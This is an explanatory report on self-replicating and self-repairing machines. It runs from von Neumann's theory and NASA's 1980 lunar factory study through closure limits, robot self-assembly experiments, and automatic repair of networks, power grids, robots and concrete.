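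According to an old argument, a machine can't copy itself because it would need a description of itself to build the copy. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Everyday experience seems to support this, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes.

Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, a book that Arthur Burks completed after his death, avoids the regress by dividing the machine into three units:

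- The constructor, *A*, builds any machine *X* from a description of it, written φ(*X*).
- The copier, *B*, duplicates any description without carrying it out.
- The controller, *C*, starts the other two at the right times and releases the finished machine.

Suppose someone gives this machine the description φ(*A* + *B* + *C*):

1. The copier turns the one description into three.
2. The constructor follows one of them, using it up, and builds another *A* + *B* + *C*.
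3. The controller attaches the second description to the new machine and lets it go. The parent keeps the third.

Now there are two identical machines, each with a description, and either can repeat the process.

The description covers only the three units and not itself, so there is no infinite regress. The machine uses the description twice, once as something to copy and once as instructions. It can copy the description without understanding it, just as a photocopier can copy its own manual. The argument isn't circular either, because each unit works with any description, and von Neumann defined all three before choosing which machine they should build. Living cells also use DNA in these two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it to pass it on.

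Von Neumann also considered a machine that would inspect itself and copy what it found. He thought working from a written description was simpler, because a description can be a single line of symbols, while a machine's parts connect in all directions. Using a description also keeps a real machine from copying its parent's wear, such as worn bearings.

The description can include an extra machine, *D*, such as a loom or a tractor. The parent then produces *D* along with each copy of itself. If someone changes the part of the description that covers *D*, all later generations make the new product. A random change to the part that covers *A*, *B* or *C* usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce.

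Von Neumann concluded that machines above a certain threshold of complexity can make things at least as complex as themselves, while those below it can make only simpler things. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but he had no good estimate.

He set this out in informal lectures. For a rigorous proof, he replaced the machinery with an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. A fixed rule changes each square's state based on its own state and those of its four neighbours. A "machine" is a pattern of states that extends an arm into blank squares and sets them one at a time. Freitas and Gilbreath, in their account of NASA's 1980 study, cite an estimate that a self-copying pattern of this kind would need at least 100,000 squares and a description of about a million bits.

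Von Neumann's pattern can build any machine that its grid allows, which is more than replication requires. Christopher Langton later showed that a pattern can reproduce without this universal ability (Pesavento 1995, *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*). An industrial replicator would still need some of that ability to make anything besides copies of itself.

### What the proof leaves out

Von Neumann admitted that he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. He assumed a supply of parts and left energy for later, but a real machine needs a source of both.

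The NASA team divided closure, or self-sufficiency, into three kinds. A system has matter closure if it can make and assemble all of its parts, energy closure if it can generate enough power in a usable form, and information closure if it can control all its own processes. A fully closed system still takes in sunlight and ore, but nobody has to prepare them.

The team proposed reaching closure in four phases:

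| Phase | What people supply | What the machines must do |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished parts | Assemble a copy, load its program and switch it on |
| B | More kinds of finished part | Assemble useful products as well |
| C | Metal bars, sheets and ingots | Make all the parts, including those of the part-making machines |
| D | Ore and soil | Refine the materials as well |

Phase A ends with what the team called a fertility test, in which the copy has to make a copy of its own. Phase C is a much bigger step than it may look. A robot arm that assembles another arm needs only the parts of an arm. If it has to make those parts, it also needs a lathe, and it must then be able to make another lathe for the copy to use.

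### NASA's factory on the Moon

The team's most detailed design was for phase D. A 100-tonne "seed" would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig soil from a circular pit around it. A chemical plant would separate the soil into minerals and use acid to extract metals and other elements. Other machines would cast the metals and molten rock into parts and finish them with lasers. Robots would then assemble the parts into new machines. A roof of solar cells would provide the power.

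| Subsystem | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Making parts | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
| Fixed assembly robots, warehouse and transport | 2.1–3.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| **Total** | **63.1–145.6** |

The team assumed that the factory would copy itself in one year, then estimated the mass of equipment needed to produce 100 tonnes of machinery a year. The estimated total was a range that included 100 tonnes, so the team considered the design tentatively feasible. But the estimates for some subsystems were very loose. The upper figure for making parts is about 150 times the lower one, and the lower one can't include electronics production, which the team put at 3 tonnes.

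The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) gives another group's more optimistic estimate, that a 37-tonne lunar installation could reproduce its main machines in 90 days. In that time, its chemical plant would produce 23 tonnes of aluminium, iron and silicon, plus oxygen. Those 23 tonnes are less than the installation's total mass, so a complete copy in 90 days would need the rest to come from oxygen-bearing materials or from Earth.

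The NASA team also worked out how fast its factories could multiply. If each one builds a copy every year after a year of setting up, there are 512 after ten working years. If all the factories cooperate on each new one, *N* factories finish the next in 1/*N* of a year, and the time to reach *N* factories is

*T* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*

This sum grows so slowly that it takes about 12,400 factories to reach ten years, and together they could produce 1.2 million tonnes a year. The number of factories multiplies by about 2.7 a year instead of 2 because each finished factory immediately helps build the next. But this assumes that the work can be split perfectly among thousands of sites. The team also counted two calendar years for every working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night, so these ten years of work would take twenty.

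The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take at most a trillion bits, or 125 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory card. Writing the instructions would be far harder than storing them, since they would have to cover every part, process and likely fault.

### Can the list of parts ever end?

A factory that makes its own parts needs part-making machines, whose parts need more machines. Freitas and Gilbreath give a simple condition for this chain to end. Suppose the original design has 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, *r* new kinds that weren't already on the list. If the same ratio holds at every step, the total is

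1,000 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …) = 1,000 / (1 − *r*)

This holds only if *r* is less than 1; otherwise the list of parts never ends. With *r* = 0.5, the factory needs 2,000 kinds of part, and with *r* = 0.9, it needs 10,000. Designers can reduce *r* by using the same few motors, screws and bearings everywhere, so that a new machine adds few new parts.

Materials raise a similar problem. The team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process to get enough of a given element for one kilogram of its own machinery:

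*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

Here *O* is the element's share of the machinery, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. Lunar soil is 6.8 per cent aluminium, so a kilogram of machinery that is 10 per cent aluminium needs 1.6 kilograms of soil. But the soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, so a kilogram of machinery that is 1 per cent copper would need about 750 kilograms of soil.

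The rarest necessary element therefore determines how much soil the factory has to process. The lunar design uses only 18 elements. It uses aluminium wire insulated with spun basalt, for example, to avoid needing copper. It needs 45 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of machinery, while a factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms. To make one 100-tonne copy, the lunar factory would process 4,500 tonnes of soil and the 84-element factory almost 300,000.

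Most of that effort goes into the last few per cent of the materials. In each case the team examined, a factory could get more than 90 per cent of its materials by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery. The team suggested it might be cheaper to import the rest as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. It cited earlier studies that found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was achievable, but those studies were of space factories that made other products rather than copies of themselves.

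### A tower of cubes and a plastic printer

In 2005, Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University demonstrated small robots that assembled copies of themselves. Each robot was a stack of fist-sized plastic cubes. The two halves of each cube could swivel against each other along a diagonal, and electromagnets on the faces let the cubes attach and detach.

To reproduce, a robot made of stacked cubes bent over, set down its top cube, then picked up new cubes and added them to the new stack. When the copy grew too tall for the original to reach over, the copy helped complete itself. A three-cube robot could make a copy in a couple of minutes, according to KMUW's *Birds Do It, Bees Do It, Now Robots Do Too* (2005).

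The robots made none of their own parts. Each cube already contained a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, as Weiss reported for Science News. *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005) adds that the robots drew power from contacts in the table and that the experimenters had to supply the new cubes. The robots also didn't have to copy a description, because every cube came with the complete program, as The Engineer noted. They clearly replicated, but they did only the assembly work of NASA's phase A, and they used unusually capable parts.

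RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, worked on making the parts instead. Its 3D printer lays down melted plastic in thin layers and can print many of the brackets and joints for another printer. In 2008, a second printer assembled from such parts began to make parts for a third.

RepRap could not make its motors, circuit boards, heated nozzle, steel rods, belts or screws. People had to supply these parts and the plastic, then assemble each printer. Hobbyists were happy to do this because they got a cheap, useful machine, and they built thousands. RepRap's spread shows that a replicator with low closure can multiply if people want it enough to do the rest of the work.

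The cubes could assemble parts but not make them, while the printer could only make them. A machine that combined these abilities would still need to be supplied with motors and electronics, which neither project could produce.

### The last four tonnes

Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 96 per cent of its own mass, so each copy needs 4 tonnes of imported parts. After ten doublings, one factory has become 1,024. The 1,023 new copies need 4,092 tonnes of imports, and the factories make the other 98,208 tonnes themselves. If each factory could make only 90 per cent of its own mass, the imports would come to 10,230 tonnes.

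Even if factories on the Moon saved 96 per cent of the freight, their imports would have to double as often as the factories do, and the tenth doubling alone would take 2,048 tonnes. If suppliers can deliver only 40 tonnes a year, they can support at most ten new factories a year. Starting from one factory, with annual doubling and no stockpiling, growth is exponential for the first four years, until there are 16 factories. After that, the total rises by ten a year, reaching 76 after ten years instead of 1,024.

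If each copy has mass *m* and closure *c*, and suppliers deliver *S* tonnes of imports a year, the factories can add at most *S* / (*m*(1 − *c*)) copies a year. Raising closure from 96 to 98 per cent doubles this limit. Only full closure, or imports that grow as fast as the factories, lets exponential growth continue.

The percentage by mass is also a poor guide to how hard the missing parts are to make. L5 News' *Off Planet Industry* describes a planned space factory that would take in about 150,000 tonnes of material, only 4,900 of them from Earth. The imports included 21 tonnes of dopants, about 0.01 per cent of the total mass. Dopants are the trace ingredients that let silicon work in a solar cell, and without them the factory could not have made working cells from its 27,000 tonnes of silicon.

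A robot needs ball bearings and computer chips to work, so one with 99.9 per cent of its mass in place but no processor is useless. The parts a factory can't yet make are also likely to be the hardest to add, because heavy parts such as frames and foundations are mostly simple, while light ones tend to need purer materials, tighter tolerances and more specialised machines. A single machine that prints patterns on the most advanced chips weighs more than 100 tonnes, as much as the whole lunar seed. A replicator could use older, simpler chips, which require much lighter equipment, but it would then have less computing power or use more electricity.

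On Earth, the equivalent of an import is anything that still requires human labour. A robot factory in an industrial region can order bearings and chips, so it could start with low closure. But low closure would limit how fast it could grow, because its suppliers would have to expand too, and most of them need workers.

### A network of factories

A set of factories is a more plausible self-replicator than a single robot, according to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note. It argues that individual robots probably won't be able to copy themselves, but that factories making parts for one another's machines could together reproduce the whole set. Forethought expects many of the first robots in these factories to be humanoid, because most existing equipment is designed for people, with more specialised machines taking over later.

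The world economy already has full closure in parts, materials and energy, because its factories, mines and power stations make everything needed to build more factories, mines and power stations. Freitas and Gilbreath make the same point about industrial economies, which they describe as humans and machines reproducing together. So the list of parts needed for self-copying is finite, at least for a very large system, but the world's machines can't supply their own labour.

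A network makes closure easier mainly because factories can share equipment. Suppose the smallest practical electronics plant weighs 5,000 tonnes but can supply 1,000 factories of 100 tonnes each. If every factory had to contain its own electronics plant, a copy would weigh 5,100 tonnes, and a factory that builds 100 tonnes of machinery a year would take 51 years to make one. If 1,000 factories share the plant, the network weighs 105,000 tonnes, and the factories, building at the same rate, can duplicate it in just over a year.

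But the smallest system that can reproduce without imports is now a thousand times heavier than the original factory, and the network depends on outside suppliers until it reaches that size. Nobody knows the minimum size for a real industrial system, and Freitas and Gilbreath called the question open. The minimum depends heavily on the design. A network that used a few standard motors and simple chips might be much smaller than one that had to make everything in today's catalogues.

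One way to deal with this is to start small and raise closure gradually. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* models a lunar industry that begins with remotely operated equipment that can make only some of its own parts. As the industry grows, it adds more kinds of production until it needs no parts or operators from Earth. In the model, this takes about 20 years and as little as 12 tonnes of cargo, though the paper describes its modelling as simple. The final system includes between 60 and 100,000 humanoid robots, depending on how fast the industry grows.

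Sharing also has drawbacks. A network needs transport between its sites, and a fire at its only bearing plant could eventually stop production everywhere. The plants must also expand together. If robot production doubles in six months but a chip plant takes three years to build, chips will soon run short unless the network starts the next plant well in advance. The NASA team called this requirement throughput closure, meaning that the system can make every part and make it fast enough.

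A network does not by itself remove the need for people either. If people keep doing even a few per cent of the work, their labour, like the imported parts, has to double each time the machines do. Suppose machines do 96 per cent of the work in a network and 10,000 people do the rest. After ten doublings at the same share, the network would need more than 10 million people. Together, the world's factories can already make all the necessary parts, so the harder task in closing such a network is automating the jobs that people still do in it, including installation, fault-finding and repair.

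## Can small parts assemble themselves into working structures and robots?

Much of the labour left in a highly automated network of factories would be assembly and installation. Designing parts that come together correctly with little outside guidance could reduce this labour. These parts might be molecules that drift into place, small robots that join together, or standard blocks that simple robots stack and fasten.

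### Molecules that fall into place

In passive self-assembly, the parts have no motors or computers. Random motion knocks them together, and they stick where their shapes and charges match. DNA is especially easy to program because its bases pair in a fixed way, A with T and C with G. In 2006, Paul Rothemund at Caltech mixed copies of a virus's DNA strand, about 7,000 bases long, with more than 200 short strands. He had designed each short strand to bind to separate stretches of the long one and pull them together. As the mixture cooled, billions of the long strands folded at once into flat shapes, such as a smiling face about 100 nanometres across.

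The sequences of the short strands determine the shape, so a different shape needs different strands. Mistakes mostly correct themselves, because a part in the wrong place is usually held by fewer bonds and soon comes loose. The average time before random motion breaks a bond is proportional to *e* raised to the power *E*/*kT*, where *E* is the energy needed to break it and *kT* is the typical energy of random motion. If a part forms two bonds of 10 *kT* each in the right place but only one in the wrong place, it comes loose from the wrong place about *e*¹⁰, or 22,000, times as fast. But if the bonds are too strong, parts stay wherever they first touch, which is why chemists start with a hot mixture and cool it slowly.

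Random thermal motion is far too weak to assemble large parts. Lifting a 280-gram part by one centimetre takes almost 7 billion billion times the thermal energy *kT* at room temperature. Large parts therefore need their own motors, or machines to move them.

### A thousand joints

The more joints a structure has, the more likely it is that at least one is bad. If 1,000 joints each succeed with a probability of 99.9 per cent, independently of one another, the chance that all of them are sound is

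0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Almost two in three structures would have a bad joint. If each joint were 99.99 per cent reliable, about 90 per cent of structures would have no bad joints.

Inspection can achieve more. Suppose a robot checks each joint right after making it, detects 99 per cent of the bad ones and redoes those until they pass. Only about one joint in 100,000 then stays bad, and 99 per cent of structures are faultless. The robot has to check joints during assembly because it may not be able to reach a bad one deep inside a finished structure. A structure with a million joints would still have about ten bad ones on average, so very large structures must also tolerate some faults.

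### A thousand robots in formation

Harvard's Kilobots are robots about 3 centimetres wide that shuffle across a table on vibrating legs. In 2014, the Harvard team got 1,024 of them to arrange themselves into two flat shapes, one at a time, and each shape took about 12 hours. Only a few robot swarms had exceeded 100 members by then, according to the Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm*.

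Every robot carries the same program and a picture of the target shape. To start, a person packs the robots together and places four "seed" robots beside them to mark where the shape should begin. The other robots then follow these rules:

1. Robots on the outer edge of the group set off at random intervals, to avoid traffic jams, and follow the edge towards the seeds.
2. Each robot measures its distance from nearby robots by the brightness of their infrared signals. With distances to three stationary neighbours that are not in a straight line, it can calculate its own position.
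3. Once inside the target shape, it keeps moving until it is about to leave the shape again or reaches a stationary robot in the same layer. Then it stops for good.

No central computer directs the robots' movements, and the robots help correct one another's errors. A robot with a jammed motor can't detect that it has stopped, but its neighbours can, because its distance from them does not change as expected. The stopped robot can then restart its motors or signal the others to go around it. The robots finished the shapes without human intervention, although the shapes were slightly warped.

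The Kilobots don't attach to one another, so they create a formation rather than a solid object. In National Geographic's *A swarm of a thousand cooperative self-organising robots*, Michael Rubenstein, who led the work, says that a docking mechanism tends to determine the design of the rest of the robot. He also points out that fire ants can form a bridge when they reach water without being given a picture of one, which robots can't yet do.

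### Robots that grow by adding parts

Modular robots can attach to one another. Hod Lipson, whose laboratory built the self-copying cubes in 2005, has since worked on a more flexible system at Columbia University. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes the system's bar-shaped modules, called Truss Links. Each weighs 280 grams, has its own motors and batteries, and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. Freely swivelling magnets at each end let the links connect at many angles.

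A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, seven links grew into a more capable robot:

1. Three links formed a triangle, and another three formed a three-pointed star.
2. The triangle and star joined to make a flat diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
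4. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope.

"Metabolism" here means adding and discarding whole links. In another test, the robot dropped a link simulating a dead battery and picked up a replacement. The robots did not make the links themselves, and each link contains more than $200 of materials.

A person controlled the robots from a keyboard in every physical test, sometimes by starting pre-programmed motions, and corrected errors by trying again. Folding the tetrahedron was especially hard. Over 37 attempts, the researchers moved and tilted the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator learned the controls. They first succeeded on the sixth attempt after the last of these adjustments.

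The researchers simulated 2,000 runs of 20 minutes with random commands to see whether the shapes might form by chance. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 per cent of runs, but the tetrahedron never did. Wyder and colleagues still conclude that links could grow this way even if they acted at random. That may be true in principle, but the tetrahedron's absence from all 2,000 runs suggests a probability of at most about 0.15 per cent per run. At that rate, a tetrahedron would take at least 220 hours to appear on average.

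A finished robot can help another one assemble. One tetrahedron with a walking stick reached down from a raised platform and lifted the middle of a flat group of links so that they could close into another tetrahedron. With the final setup, this worked in three of ten attempts.

Robots of this kind are hard to scale up because each added link has its own motors and batteries, and the robot's weight grows faster than the holding force of the magnets where several links meet.

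### Cells that gather more cells

Xenobots are clumps of living frog cells, less than a millimetre across, that swim by beating tiny hairs on their surface. *Biological Robots* describes how Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues used computer simulations to find promising shapes for early xenobots, then combined and sculpted the cells to match.

In 2021, members of the same group reported that xenobots swimming among loose frog stem cells pushed some of them into piles. Within days, the larger piles developed into new xenobots that could swim and gather cells themselves. The process usually stopped after one or two generations. A computer search found a C-shaped design for the parent, and xenobots that a person cut to that shape extended the process to at most four generations.

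Each xenobot repeated the gathering, but it did not make the cells or give them a plan. People supplied the stem cells from frog embryos and kept the conditions in the dish suitable. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* explains that the cells carry the ordinary frog genome, which would normally produce a tadpole but can produce a xenobot in a different setting. Similarly, every Cornell cube already contained the complete program.

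Cells are much better than Truss Links at correcting errors, because they can move, stick together and rearrange themselves. When researchers cut xenobots halfway through, the xenobots closed the wound within 15 minutes, according to the review *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* reports that adult human windpipe cells can also form moving bodies, without genetic changes. But these bodies are tiny and soft and need a suitable liquid, so they are more promising for medicine than for construction.

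### Termites and foam bricks

A structure can be lighter and cheaper if its parts don't need motors. In TERMES, another Harvard project, small wheeled robots carry foam bricks, build staircases with them and climb the stairs to add more bricks.

The robots' design was inspired by termites, which build mounds without a leader by responding to changes that other termites have made. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) explains how software turns a user's specification of the finished structure into rules for the robots. The rules include one-way routes across the structure and conditions for adding a brick, such as not leaving a step too high for the next robot to climb. These rules encode the plan, and each robot uses the half-built structure to determine what remains to be done.

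Each robot can work without tracking how many others there are. According to the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, the robots can recover when someone changes the structure unexpectedly, and a broken robot does not stop the others. But the physical demonstration used only three robots, and foam bricks can't support much weight.

### NASA's lattice builders

NASA's ARMADAS project built with much stronger blocks. Each is an open frame of plastic and carbon fibre, about 30 centimetres across and 290 grams in weight. Gregg, Catanoso and colleagues describe in *Ultra-light, strong, and self-reprogrammable mechanical metamaterials* how three robots built a shelter from 256 of these blocks. Two robots moved over the outside like inchworms, one carrying blocks and the other putting them in place. The third crawled through the inside and fastened the blocks together.

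Unlike the TERMES robots, these followed a central plan. People worked out the order of the blocks and the robots' routes in advance, and a computer sent commands such as "step forward". The robots had no cameras and kept track of their position by moving from one block to the next.

The shape of the blocks corrected small errors. The robot placing a block could be off by up to 1.78 centimetres in any direction, and guides and claws on the fastening robot would pull the block to within 0.1 millimetres of its proper position. Because each block lines up with its neighbours, the robots' errors don't accumulate as the structure grows.

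The build took 100.4 hours of running time, or about 23.5 minutes per block, not counting nights and other pauses. The robots had many mechanical faults:

| Robot and job | Operations | Faults | Faults a person fixed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying blocks | 14,185 | 218 | 118 |
| Placing blocks | 478 | 10 | 7 |
| Moving through the structure | 711 | 46 | 30 |
| Fastening block faces | 596 | 33 | 7 |

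Gregg and colleagues report success rates between 95.8 and 99.2 per cent, counting only the faults in the last column as failures. People intervened 162 times, or about once every 37 minutes of running time. They also assembled the blocks from moulded faces, loaded each one onto the carrying robot, changed the fastening robot's batteries and sometimes swapped in a spare robot. The researchers traced many of the carrying robot's faults to a cracked strut and a worn belt, and have since redesigned both parts.

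The robot measured the turning force on each fastener, so it could detect one that had not locked and try again. Of the 33 faults, 26 needed no repair by hand, and most of those disappeared after a retry. Without retries, the chance of fastening all 596 faces at that fault rate would have been practically zero. The robots can also unfasten a block and move it elsewhere, so they could in principle replace a damaged one.

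### Robots that assemble robots

MIT's Center for Bits and Atoms wants block-building robots to build more robots as well. Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022), in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, calculate how this could speed up construction. Suppose robots are building a solid cube that is *L* blocks wide. It contains *L*³ blocks, and the average trip to deliver one is proportional to *L*. The time therefore depends on who does the work:

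| Builders | Construction time grows as | If the cube is twice as wide, it takes |
|---|---|---|
| One small robot | *L*⁴ | 16 times as long |
| *L* small robots | *L*³ | 8 times as long |
| A mix of small and larger robots | *L*² | 4 times as long |

The larger robots help because small ones can join blocks near the supply point, and a larger robot can then carry the whole group in one trip. In a simulation of building a cone, the best mix of robots placed 9 to 80 per cent more material per unit of robot than a single assembler. The advantage was smallest for finely detailed shapes, where more blocks had to be placed one at a time.

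The larger assemblers existed only as conceptual drawings, and the self-replication took place only in simulation. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs the centre, said in an MIT News article that a fully autonomous version was still years away.

The group later got a real robot to assemble another of the same size. *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, 2024) describes a robot made of eight modules: two grippers, two wrists and four elbows. A person handed the first robot finished modules one at a time. The robot stacked them, and heaters in the modules melted solder to join them. Each joint took about six minutes. When the stack grew too tall, the half-built robot bent down so the first could reach the top, much as the Cornell robots had done.

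The second robot then helped to build a small beam. It did not build a third robot, so the system has not passed the fertility test that NASA's lunar study proposed for the simplest stage of replication. The robots were also unreliable. In a separate test, a robot walking back and forth failed 7.1 per cent of the time, mainly because it couldn't detect a missed step. If that is the failure rate per step, it would complete a 20-step trip only about 23 per cent of the time.

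In November 2025, Smith, Richard and colleagues presented a new robot for handling groups of blocks and software that lets people change a design during construction. They used the system to build several objects about a metre in size. Gershenfeld's slides for a 2026 NASA workshop, reproduced in *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), still list self-reproducing robots among his current projects.

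### Blocks compared with ordinary manufacturing

Gregg and colleagues calculate that their three robots built 20,000 cubic millimetres of structure per second, faster than typical 3D printing. But most of that volume is air, and the robots added about three-quarters of a kilogram of material an hour. Injection moulding usually takes a minute or less to form a small plastic part, so moulding a block's six faces probably took less machine time than the robots needed to add the block to the shelter. Several teams of robots could work in parallel, but that would require more robots and more people to deal with faults.

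A cube of 27 ARMADAS blocks weighs about 8 kilograms and held more than 900 kilograms before a fastener broke. NASA compares the lattice to bridges, aircraft wings and the trusses of the International Space Station. Gregg and colleagues are more cautious, expecting it to match the stiffness of the best space trusses if the blocks contain continuous carbon fibres instead of the short, chopped fibres they used. Ordinary concrete can withstand almost 3,000 times as much pressure but is more than 200 times as dense, so the lattice is better suited to large, light frames than to foundations.

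The joints are often the weakest point. In MIT's tests, a single plastic block withstood an average pull of 211 newtons, but two blocks clipped together came apart at 83. A part moulded or cast in one piece has no joints, though if it breaks, a robot can't simply replace the damaged section.

Blocks can form more than plain frames. Robohub describes four types of MIT block that could be combined into wings or turbine blades whose shape changes with the wind. *Reconfigurable Structural Robotic Assembly* (August 2026) presented blocks that align themselves and showed a chair made from them supporting a person who leaned back. In space, robots could unpack flat parts and assemble them into a telescope larger than the rocket that carried them.

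ARMADAS blocks are 30 centimetres wide, too large to form a ball bearing or a computer chip. Smaller blocks allow finer detail, but halving their width means it takes eight times as many to fill the same space. A cubic metre holds about 35 ARMADAS blocks, compared with a million one-centimetre blocks. At 23.5 minutes per block, one team of robots would need about 45 years to place the million, though robots could presumably handle small blocks faster. Molecular manufacturing, which would build with parts the size of molecules, would need far more assemblers working at once.

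Buildings may be a better use for blocks, because they are large and repetitive. In April 2026, MIT News reported that researchers at the centre expected robot-assembled blocks to compete with existing methods on cost and construction time. They had not yet established how durable or fire-resistant such buildings would be. Ordinary factories would still have to make the blocks and the robots' motors, batteries and electronics, though using a few standard blocks would reduce the number of different parts needed.

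## Can robots and infrastructure repair themselves?

Few real repairs are as simple as replacing a damaged block in a lattice. A repair usually has five steps: detecting a fault, diagnosing the cause, reaching the broken part, mending or replacing it, and testing the result. Software already does much of the detection and some of the diagnosis, and people do most of the rest.

### A faulty network link

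*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Microsoft employees, describes how technicians repair network links in the company's data centres. Many of these links are glass fibres that plug into transceivers, finger-sized devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. A speck of dirt on the end of a fibre can make the link fail or work only some of the time.

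Software notices the errors and creates a repair ticket with the link's location. It often can't determine the cause, so technicians start with the easiest fix and go further each time the fault returns:

1. They pull out the transceiver, wait a few seconds and push it back in. This restarts it and can improve the electrical contact.
2. They clean and inspect the transceiver and the ends of the fibres. A fast link can have eight fibres in one cable, and each needs its own inspection.
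3. They replace the transceiver and then the cable, which usually means laying new fibre beside and above the racks.
4. They replace the network card or switch that the link plugs into.

The whole process usually takes days, or hours if the repair is urgent. It can also cause new faults, because moving one cable to reach another can disturb the links next to it.

Outside data centres, the division of labour is similar. In the long-distance networks that *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (2026) describes, alarms help staff locate a fault, and field technicians then mend the fibre or replace the failed module. Power companies also automate the early steps more than the later ones:

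| Step | Data-centre link | Overhead power line |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software | Sensors and software |
| Diagnosis | Software finds the link; technicians find the cause | Software finds the section; a crew finds the damage |
| Access | Technicians, with robots on trial | A crew |
| Replacement | Technicians, with robots on trial | A crew |
| Testing | Technicians and software | A crew and software |

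### Working around the damage

A system can often restore its service without mending anything. Power companies call a grid "self-healing" if it does this automatically. Suppose a line supplies 3,000 homes in three sections of 1,000, with remotely controlled switches between the sections. Another switch, normally open, connects the far end to a neighbouring line. A tree then falls on the middle section:

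1. A circuit breaker at the start of the line cuts the power to all 3,000 homes.
2. The breaker closes again after a moment, because many faults are brief, such as a branch brushing the wire. The tree is still there, so the breaker reopens.
3. Sensors detected a surge of current at the switch before the middle section but not at the one after it. Software infers that the fault lies between them and opens both switches.
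4. The breaker closes and restores power to the first section. The switch at the far end also closes, so the neighbouring line supplies the third section, provided it has enough spare capacity.

Within minutes, 2,000 homes have power again. The other 1,000 have to wait for a crew to remove the tree and mend the wire. In a 2014 report on five American utilities, the US Department of Energy found that, in the best cases, systems of this kind cut the number of customers who lost power in an outage by 45 per cent and the total time without power by 51 per cent.

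Robots can work around damage too. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) describes a neural network that controls many kinds of legged and wheeled robot. The researchers, who work for Skild AI, trained it in simulation on about 100,000 randomly generated bodies. The network gets no description of the body it is controlling, so it has to learn how to move from how the body responds to its commands. Earlier controllers typically used a few hundred milliseconds of history, while this one can use up to about 18 seconds, including previous falls. On an unstable two-legged robot without ankle motors, it fell at first but walked steadily on the third try.

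The same ability helps when a familiar body changes. The researchers damaged real robots, or imitated damage by locking joints in software:

| Damage | Response | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| One knee locked | Tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs | 2–3 seconds |
| Wheels locked | Changed from rolling to walking | No figure |
| Lower legs cut off | Stepped in place, then moved forwards with large swings of the thighs | 7–8 seconds |

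Liu and colleagues also give the time for the robot without lower legs as "tens of seconds". They report no success rates for these damage tests. Their measured results come from simulations of ten undamaged robots that the network had not trained on. Under the network's control, these robots covered an average of 96 per cent of the distance to a goal, compared with 99 per cent under controllers trained on each robot. Skild AI's *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025) reports that a robot flipped over when it lost its lower legs while using a controller trained on only one robot.

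These tests involved only walking and rolling, and a gripper with a broken finger may have no other way to hold a part. A four-legged robot walking on three legs also puts a third more weight on each leg on average, so the remaining joints will probably wear out sooner. The greatest benefit may be that a damaged robot can walk to a repair station instead of having to be fetched.

In 2020, Northrop Grumman's MEV-1 spacecraft docked with Intelsat 901, a communications satellite that was running low on fuel. MEV-1 used its own thrusters to steer the pair for about five years, without refilling the satellite's tank.

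### Concrete that closes its cracks

Bacterial concrete at least partially mends the damaged part. It also avoids the problem of reaching the damage, because its limestone-forming bacteria are already in place when a crack opens.

Bacteria take weeks to close cracks in concrete. *The healing performance of aerobic-anaerobic composite microbial self-healing recycled concrete* reports little change in cracks 0.3 millimetres wide during the first three days, while the bacteria became active. The cracks closed fastest between days 3 and 14 and had almost stopped closing by day 28.

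Wider cracks are harder to fill because a crack twice as wide needs twice as much limestone but has the same wall area. *Microbial Mineral Gel Network for Enhancing the Performance of Recycled Concrete*, a review, cites an experiment in which cracks of up to 0.63 millimetres closed completely in 56 days. In *Characteristics of bacteria based self healing rubberized concrete*, cracks of 0.41 to 1.25 millimetres were 88 to 90 per cent closed after 28 days and fully closed after 80, while cracks in concrete without bacteria stayed open. In computer simulations from *Finite element simulation of bacterial self-healing in concrete*, however, cracks wider than 0.8 millimetres did not close completely, because the dissolved ingredients spread through them too slowly.

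Another review, *Microbially induced calcite precipitation (MICP)*, reports that laboratories have used bacteria to seal cracks up to 2 millimetres wide. But it finds bacteria competitive with chemical sealants only for cracks up to about 0.5 millimetres wide, and identifies regulations and standards as an important limit on their use.

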